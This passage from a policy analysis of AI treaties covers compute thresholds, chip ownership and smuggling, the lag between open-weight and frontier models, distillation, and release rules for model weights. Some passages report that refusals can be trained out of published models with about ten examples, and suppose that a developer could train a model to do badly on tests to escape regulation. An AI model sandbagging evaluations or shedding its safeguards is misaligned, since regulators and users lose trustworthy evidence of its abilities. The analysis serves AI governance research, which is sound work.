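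Training-compute thresholds miss the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, counts this compute. It suggests that a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or tries each problem many times. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, but it means an actor below the threshold deserves more attention if it has plenty of chips to run its model. Such an actor may also be easier to find. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of compute when the model is run, only large clusters could supply it, and signatories might already monitor those. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft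 treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any of the biggest American owners. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

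China's share is larger when compute is counted by location. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference between this 10% and the earlier 5%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would raise the 5% to about 8%.

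The owners are often not the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Microsoft and Amazon, which own far more, have less advanced laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much capacity the leading developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
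|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

If OpenAI stopped all its other work, it could perform 10²⁶ operations with this capacity in about 40 hours, and SpaceXAI could do the same in less than five days. Any of the five companies could pass any compute threshold now in law many times a year. In practice, they use much of the capacity to serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. At least in 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

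The five developers used about six million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30% of the world's stock. The rest ran video and advertising recommendations, served cloud customers of every kind, or went to developers further from the frontier. A list of large chip owners would therefore include many companies with no plans to train a frontier model and omit two of the three largest users in the table. Signatories need a list of users to identify the developers, in addition to a list of owners to locate the chips.

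### Suppliers and cloud hosts

Neither list includes the few companies that make the chips. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the rest comes from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most designers have no factories, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. The specialized memory that each chip needs comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

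Huawei depends on a separate supply chain because of American export controls. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, produces the silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and SMIC's capacity does not seem to be the main constraint on their production. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (bare pieces of silicon) a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. But the finished chips also need a type of memory that China makes little of. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

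Huawei can supply enough chips for a large training run, even though its output is a small share of Nvidia's. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre. If Horinger's chips trained as efficiently as H100s, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. An agreement that controlled Nvidia and TSMC but not Huawei and SMIC would keep China well behind in total compute but would not stop it from exceeding a compute cap.

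Suppliers train few or no frontier models, but they can meet both parts of the coverage test through their customers. A supplier that keeps selling to buyers outside the monitored sites lets them exceed the limit. Suppliers also have information that signatories need, such as how many chips left the factory and who bought them. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold, because so few factories can make the chips. That advantage depends on the agreement covering all the factories, including some in places with no frontier developer.

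Cloud hosts matter because so many developers rent their chips. Inspectors who visited Anthropic's offices would find almost none of the chips that train its models. Its hosts, mainly Amazon and Google, know how many chips it uses and for how long, so they can calculate the most compute it could have used in a training run. They can also cut off a customer that breaks the rules, including a foreign one that local law doesn't reach. Somebody has to combine the hosts' records, because a developer may use several hosts. OpenAI, for example, rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others.

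The revoked American order tried a similar approach, requiring cloud companies as well as developers to report clusters that had high-speed connections between the chips and ran faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 H100s, three times as many as a customer needs to reach the order's 10²⁶-operation threshold in 90 days. An agreement could avoid this mismatch by using the formula above to derive the limit for hosts from the limit for developers.

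### Why the list goes out of date

Algorithmic progress may be much faster than the threefold a year that Scher and colleagues assume. Barnett cites estimates from three to 60, and the difference is enormous after only two years:

| | At 3× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction after two years | 9-fold | 3,600-fold |
| Compute for an ability that first took 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
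| Time needed on 16 H100s | Under seven months | About half a day |

At the low rate, an unmonitored cluster could produce a previously out-of-reach ability with just over half a year of computing. At the high rate, the compute needed falls below even the 10²² threshold for approval, and one chip could reproduce the ability in about eight days. Progress may not continue at either rate, and it comes unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. They consider such sudden advances particularly dangerous because signatories might get little warning.

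To keep the same abilities above the threshold, signatories would have to lower it tenfold about every two years at the low rate, or every seven months at the high one. Regulators who want to cover only the leaders have to raise it instead, because more and more ordinary models exceed any fixed number. Epoch AI bases this second conclusion on its projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2030. An agreement therefore needs a falling threshold if its purpose is to prevent dangerous models, and a rising one if its purpose is to limit the pace of the frontier. California has left the question open by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify them.

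Chip numbers change quickly too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the world's stock nine months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A list of owners compiled at the start of a negotiation could be badly wrong by the time states ratify the treaty.

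Developers may also stop needing one large site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that training spread over many small sites could exceed 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and even 10²⁶ FLOP, although nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre. Signatories could respond by allowing fewer chips outside monitored sites, but Barnett warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, not just its speed.

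A list by country is harder to draw up because developers can rent chips abroad. American rules generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, with some restrictions, and Epoch AI's ownership figures and smuggling estimates both exclude this rented computing. A Chinese developer that appears to own too few chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP might reach it by renting a data centre's chips in Malaysia or the Gulf. The chips' owner and the state hosting them could both be signatories even if the developer using them is not.

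Even the approximate number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The low end is nine times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and there is no reason to think that any one developer has most of these chips.

Secret state projects would be the hardest to list. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret facilities probably did not exist, but that governments might build them as they come to see AI as decisive for their power. Barnett adds that negotiations could encourage hoarding, because a government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand. Even an innocent state may have chips in military data centres that it doesn't want foreigners to see.

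### How signatories can find chips

Large sites are fairly easy to find. A cluster that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days draws about as much electricity as 35,000 average American homes, and its cooling equipment and power lines show up in satellite images. Analysts can also estimate a site's computing capacity from outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images with a model of how much heat the visible cooling equipment can remove, then checks the result against company statements and the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

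Smaller sites are harder to detect. A cluster able to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days uses about as much power as 350 homes and could fit inside an ordinary office or factory. Sixteen chips use less power than 20 homes. Satellites are little help in finding sites this small. Even for large sites, the public record is incomplete. In early 2026, Epoch AI's directory of frontier data centres covered only a minority of the world's AI compute.

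For the rest, investigators must rely on records and people. Sales and customs data can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Scher and colleagues would combine such data with compulsory reporting by owners, intelligence work, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). Governments would probably do better with these methods than researchers do with public data, but nobody has tested how much better.

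Chips that signatories began monitoring at the factory are the easiest to account for, and those sold over the past several years are the hardest, particularly if they passed through smugglers who kept no records. Every year without a tracking system adds more chips that are hard to trace. Barnett classes the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse.

A secret project also needs researchers who can advance the frontier, and there are so few of them that rivals might notice if many of the best stopped publishing or moved to the same city. This clue becomes less useful as AI takes over more of the research.

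A signatory has to find its own chips, then convince its rivals that it has no others and that the ones they can see are not training a forbidden model. Inspectors need to distinguish training from ordinary use without learning the owner's secrets, and Barnett notes that states might not trust the tools for this. As a last resort, a state could disconnect its chips from power and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but it would lose all the income from those chips.

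## Identifying developers by what their models can do

A chip count shows what a developer could train, but is a poor guide to how capable its models are. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scores about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which may have taken 86 times as much compute. Better algorithms explain only a little of the difference. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed, which would amount to a cut of less than half between the two releases. The EU's compute threshold covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Signatories therefore have to test models as well as count chips, and measure how far each developer is behind the leaders.

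### How to measure a lag

A developer's lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of ability and the developer's own first model to match it. Measuring this lag requires a scale that works for both old and new models. No single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) stays useful for long enough, because the best models soon solve nearly all of an old one and weaker models fail nearly all of a new one.

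CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. Epoch AI's index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

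The next step is to compare release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026, 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag grows daily until the follower's next release, so a figure from release day makes the follower look closest to the leader.

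Raschka's figures measure the backward-looking lag, or how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. An agreement that holds back today's best models depends on the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will take to match them, which nobody can know in advance. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that Moonshot's latest model had a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The analyst expected Moonshot to need about 8.6 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. The forward-looking figure was longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

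Moonshot may have been quicker than that. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 in November, just under seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, which scaling01 rates about level with Fable 5. The comparison is rough because Raschka and scaling01 used different indices.

### Why estimates range from two months to ten

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the rule for declaring a match, even when the data are the same. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the history of closed ones on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval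 of 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI's October 2025 study had found an average lag of three months since January 2023, but the increase from three to four months is smaller than the difference between the results of these methods.

Developers can also raise their scores by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, or on the benchmark questions themselves. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models about two months older. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some private ones, put it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

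Private tests have biases too, some of which exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Closed developers also submit more models to many tests, so one of theirs is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck.

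Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the lag look shorter than it is. Most studies date a model from its release, but Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least six weeks before its launch, and OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). If leaders wait longer than followers to release finished models, the lag between finished models is longer than the lag between released ones.

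The lag also depends on the ability being tested. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of long simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long attacks to test with and because a model may get stuck from poor planning rather than poor hacking.

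CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a cyber lag of about four months, judging by the release date of the model that GLM-5.2 matched, but a general lag of about six months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and estimates a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which followed in August.

| Source | Who is behind | Ability | Lag in months |
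|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight models | General | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese models | General | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
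| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | General, private tests | 8–10 |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 |

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the Chinese lag in the table is longer than the open-weight lag. This is mainly because the Chinese average includes the period before mid-2024, when the best open-weight models were often American and Chinese developers were much further behind. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Chinese open-weight models are now ahead of American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

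Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight developers take about half as long to catch up in each new generation of models as in the last, most recently 4.8 or six months, depending on which closed model they measure from. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months by Mozilla, which advocates open models. Mozilla also calculates that the length of task models can handle is doubling faster for open-weight models than for closed ones. The cyber lag measured by AISI has shrunk from the six to ten months it found for most 2025 models. By contrast, *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag has grown since January 2025, and scaling01's trend lines on Epoch AI's index never meet. AISI provides the best evidence that the lag is shrinking, since it tested both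 the open and closed models itself, but its recent figure comes from just two open-weight models. Signatories would be unwise to build either trend into an agreement.

### Which lag matters for which agreement

A release rule that holds back hacking ability depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in that ability. The table puts the lag at four to seven months, so cautious signatories would plan for four. Even four months may be an overestimate if an unusually fast follower releases a model.

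For a compute cap or a halt, when a developer finishes a model matters more than when it publishes one, and general ability matters more than skill at one task. Of the available estimates, the private-test lag of eight to ten months comes closest to measuring this, though it still relies on release dates. Catching up after a halt may take longer than that lag.

Commercial pressure on an agreement comes from the tasks where outsiders' models lag least. A customer who wants cheap software help cares little how a model scores on secret reasoning tests. If an outsider's model is two months behind on everyday tasks, signatory companies will start losing sales long before the outsider could build the most dangerous models.

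These lags don't measure danger directly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the frontier on cyber tasks, yet it turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. An agreement meant to prevent a particular harm needs a fixed danger threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended network without help, as well as a threshold based on distance from the best model.

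### How distillation works

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer shorten its lag without a matching increase in chips. It usually takes these steps:

1. The developer opens accounts with the stronger model's provider. If the provider forbids distillation, it can spread its requests over many accounts or go through a reseller.
2. It sends questions chosen for abilities its own model lacks, such as repairing large programs, and saves the answers.
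3. It throws out bad answers. For code, it can do this by running the program.
4. It trains its own model on the rest. For each word fragment in an answer, a program adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that fragment after the ones before it.
5. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers, and train towards the answers with the best grades.

In the original form of distillation, the weaker model learns to match the probability that the stronger model gives to every possible next fragment of text. This normally requires access to the stronger model's internal scores. A user with an ordinary account gets only the finished text, which carries less information but still contains worked solutions that the stronger model learned to produce using a great deal of compute.

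Copying them costs very little compute. Suppose a developer collects ten million answers averaging 2,000 word fragments each, and uses them to train a model with 30 billion weights that it has downloaded. At six operations per weight for each fragment, that takes

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

A developer with sixteen H100s could fine-tune a small existing model to reproduce some of a frontier model's abilities in less than a week, because someone else has already paid for the expensive main training run. Scher and colleagues would leave that many chips unmonitored, and the run would not reach even their threshold for approval. A model this small could not absorb everything a frontier model can do, but one ten times larger would still be below their limit on fine-tuning.

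### How much Chinese developers owe to it

American accusations multiplied in 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested Z.ai illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Distillation from Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be a full explanation, because Anthropic released that model only 19 days before GLM-5.2 came out, which left time for a last round of copying but not much more. GPT-5.5 had been available for almost eight weeks.

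Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that official tests support such accusations, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores would suggest. But a developer that had concentrated on popular coding benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

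According to scaling01, Anthropic has also reported several times that it traced distillation to Chinese laboratories. scaling01 concludes that distillation accounts for some of their progress, but that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much. Providers can count suspicious accounts and the exchanges on them, but this measures how much a developer copied, not how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the two.

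There are other explanations for the fast progress. scaling01 points out that following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which direction works, and that Chinese developers may be training towards well-known benchmarks. Looking only at the fastest-improving companies also makes fast progress seem more typical than it is. Cloutier and colleagues describe rivals working out and reproducing a leader's methods, with distillation speeding up the process. Z.ai, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training after the main run. That does not rule out distillation, since training on another model's answers is one kind of post-training.

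Signatories have to test a developer's models regardless of how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal, a developer with a few hundred chips can get close to the frontier while leaders sell access to their models, and a list of large chip owners will not include that developer. Even if distillation matters little, the same developer might still do well through better methods.

How distillation affects an agreement depends on what leading developers continue to sell. Outsiders cannot copy answers from a model that signatories keep entirely in-house, so a rule restricting releases slows distillation as well as sales. Under a compute cap, leaders would still sell their existing models, and distillers could keep approaching the level of those models but would need their own research to go far beyond it.

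### What compute tests and capability tests get wrong

A compute test can miss capable developers and burden harmless ones at the same threshold. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and scores 126 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 141. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore put duties on the developer of a new model with GPT-4's compute and score, but not on the developer of a much stronger model like gpt-oss-120b. Regulators could also easily miss an improvement like GLM-5.3, particularly if they looked only at main training runs. The great advantage of a compute test is that signatories can apply it before a model exists.

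Capability tests usually come after training, too late for an agreement meant to prevent the model from being built. They also miss models that developers never submit. Even with full access, testers can underestimate a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 5–10% without a special prompt from Z.ai. A developer that wanted to avoid coverage could also train its model to do badly on the tests.

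A model's average score can understate its dangerous abilities. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated company attack on average, far short of the best American models' average of 28.5. But it finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. For an attacker who can try ten times, the best attempt matters more than the average, although the simulation had no defenders who might have noticed the nine failures.

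Capability tests burden harmless developers when they measure the wrong thing. DeepSeek's V4 Pro would count as a frontier model on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. It scored 96% to 97% on CAISI's three competition mathematics benchmarks, where GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, but on a partly private test of abstract reasoning it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. If signatories want to prevent cyberattacks but test for mathematics, they will cover developers whose models cannot carry one out.

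### A rule that combines them

Compute is the better early warning and capability the better proof, so signatories should let either one bring a developer onto the list. They first choose a compute threshold and a danger level, measured on private tests of the ability they want to restrict. They then consider every developer whose breach would defeat the agreement's purpose:

1. **Cover** a developer if its best known model could reach the danger level before the agreement ends. Use the low end of the range for its lag.
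2. **Cover** a developer that can reach the compute threshold before the agreement ends if it trains general-purpose models and has none that independent testers can examine.
3. **Watch** any other developer that can reach the compute threshold, or whose model would reach the danger level within twice the agreement's remaining time, or that appears to be distilling a leading model on a large scale.
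4. **Review** both lists every month, and immediately when a listed developer releases a model or begins a large training run.

Where signatories' laws apply, a developer on the watch list would have to report its chips and large training runs and let testers see new models. Elsewhere, signatories would rely on public models, satellite images and cloud records. Being on the list would not limit what a developer may train. Signatories would also use the list to identify which government to approach before a developer becomes a threat.

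Reviews are monthly because the interval between them plus the testing time must be shorter than the lag, in case a developer crosses the line the day after a review. CAISI published results one week after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release and about three weeks after GLM-5.2's. If testing takes 22 days, a crossing could go undetected for 113 days with quarterly reviews, longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag, but for at most 53 days with monthly ones. The extra reviews after releases matter because models change quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 just 59 days after GLM-5.2.

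A hypothetical agreement requires signatories to wait six months before releasing any model that can reliably break into company networks. It has a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and faces three possible threats.

A start-up with 400 H100s has trained a downloaded model on answers from a leading developer's model and plans to publish the weights. Its chips can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in six months, too few for a compute test to cover it. Private cyber tests place its model five months behind the danger level, with a range of four to seven. If it progresses at 0.8 of the leaders' old pace, it would reach that level in 6.3 months by the central estimate, just after the cutoff date, but in five months by the low estimate. The first rule therefore covers the start-up, and signatories accept some risk of burdening a company whose model would not have reached the danger level by the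 cutoff date.

An advertising company has 40,000 H100s, enough to reach the threshold in about a week. It trains only systems that choose which advertisements to show, so it goes on the watch list and has no models to submit for safety tests. In the third month it hires a language-model team and could now train a general-purpose model between two monthly reviews, so it must report a large training run before starting it. That report triggers a review, and the second rule covers the company until it has a model to test.

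Suppose an army laboratory has between 5,000 and 20,000 H100s, and its government refuses all inspections. Even 5,000 chips could pass the threshold in two months. But the laboratory has never published a model, and an attack tool that stays inside an army does not give the public what the signatories are withholding. The signatories can therefore leave the laboratory on the watch list unless they have reason to expect a release or a leak. Under a ban on training such models, the second rule would cover the laboratory if there were signs that it was training general-purpose ones. It might instead be using its chips to sort satellite photographs, but only its government could prove that, by letting inspectors in.

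## Covering those who publish model weights

That agreement covers the start-up but not the much better equipped army laboratory, because only the start-up plans to publish. A release rule therefore must cover everyone who can put a capable model's weights online, including people who have never trained a model.

### What publication changes

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A releaser can delete the file from its own page, but everyone who has downloaded it keeps a perfect copy and can post it elsewhere. Licence terms are little help. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies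 that support open weights, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

Training away a published model's refusals takes only a few examples in which it complies with dangerous requests. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports an experiment that needed as few as ten examples and less than $0.20. Training a model of 100 billion weights on a hundred examples of 1,000 word fragments, five times over, takes

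6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10⁵) = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 12 minutes of computing on one H100, although a model this size needs the memory of several. The lowest compute threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more than 30,000 times higher. Users can even weaken the safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes had this effect and standard tests often failed to detect it.

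A company that sells access to a closed model can see when a customer repeatedly asks for malicious code, but nobody can see those requests when the customer runs a model privately. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers. Even a model with two trillion weights, stored in four bits each, takes up only one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. The 16-chip limit in the same draft treaty would therefore not stop a small group from running a model of that size.

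A company that sells access to a model can reconsider at any time, but a releaser makes a single decision that applies to every later user, including those who will have cheaper chips and better fine-tuning methods. A safety test on release day can cover only the uses that testers know how to try by then.

### Why a follower can matter more than the leader

A follower that publishes can undo a release rule that the leader is obeying.

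Suppose signatories agree to withhold an ability for D months, starting when the leader first has it. A non-signatory matches the leader g months later and publishes the weights. The public then has the ability for D − g months of the period in which the signatories meant to withhold it:

| Time the follower needs | 6-month rule | 12-month rule | 24-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 20 |
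| 7 months | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| 10 months | 0 | 2 | 14 |

If a leader breaks the 24-month rule by selling access and its government stops it a month later, the public has the ability for one month, and the company can monitor its customers during that time. A publisher seven months behind makes the same ability available for the remaining 17 months, without such monitoring. Under these assumptions, any publisher less than 23 months behind undermines the rule more than the leader does.

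In 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give significant help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, after an update in May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, according to Özcan and colleagues. They admit that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But DeepSeek did not need Anthropic's permission to publish R1, nor did it have to pass anyone else's test.

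The order of importance reverses if the agreement is meant to stop anyone from building such models. In a July 2026 statement (Anthropic, 2026), Dario Amodei points out that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. A rule about publishing weights would not apply to such a model.

### The chain of possible releasers

A duty works best when it falls on whoever can still stop the first copy from getting out, which for a new model is the **original developer**. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) also place the duty there. If a company uploads its model to a repository that someone else runs, the company is the "provider" with the legal duties, and the repository is not.

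An agreement should require the developer to give the weights to independent testers and wait for the results before publishing them. The testers should first train away the model's refusals, because any user can, and then measure what the model will do. Researchers are working on safeguards meant to survive such retraining, either by making the model resist it or by erasing dangerous knowledge from the weights. These methods are at an early stage, and Gomes reports that the British AI Security Institute still found them insufficient in 2025. Testers should count a safeguard only if it has survived a serious attempt to remove it.

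**People who fine-tune** a published model are far too numerous to test. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them altered versions of others. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change is significant, and suggests a threshold of one third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some six million times the compute used to remove the refusals in the calculation above. Gomes calls this a blind spot, since the most dangerous changes are among those that need the least compute. A lower threshold would not fix it, because harmless fine-tuning needs just as little.

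If testers have already examined the original model with its refusals removed, a later user who removes them does not create an untested model, so most fine-tuners need no test of their own. Those who train a model for the restricted ability, for example on working cyberattacks, or who use a great deal of compute still need one.

**Distillers** produce a new set of weights that nobody has tested, so they should have the same duty as any original developer.

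**People who re-upload or compress** a model increase its number of users more than its abilities. For example, storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, which lets the model run on cheaper machines. These people should keep a record of the model's origin with the file and not repost a model that an authority has ordered offline. Someone who posts weights that the developer never published should face stricter rules, because that person is the first to release the model. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked after the company sent download links to selected researchers. An agreement cannot usefully require a thief to test a model before releasing it, so it should require the developer to protect the weights.

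**Hosting sites** such as Hugging Face and Alibaba's Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, can ask for proof that a large new model has been tested before they list it. They need this proof because storing a model does not show them what it can do. They can also remove copies that match a withdrawn model, but matching is easy to evade because changing a single weight gives the file a new digital fingerprint. Özcan and colleagues describe a commercial scanner that has already found technical vulnerabilities in thousands of models on Hugging Face, although it does not measure dangerous abilities.

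Sites that host model weights can also affect releases by developers outside the agreement. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, even though China blocks the site. A government with authority over Hugging Face could keep a non-signatory's model off it. The developer could still release the model through ModelScope, its own website or file-sharing networks, so removing it from Hugging Face would slow its spread in the first days and do little after that.

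**Cloud companies that serve the model** can restore some of the control that publication removes. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A cloud company that runs the model for its customers can control their use just as the seller of a closed model can, so it should have the same duties. It can do much less when customers only rent chips and load the weights themselves.

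### Designs for a release rule

Amodei's July statement proposes one compulsory test for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei argues that whether open models are riskier should emerge from the testing "rather than be decided in advance".

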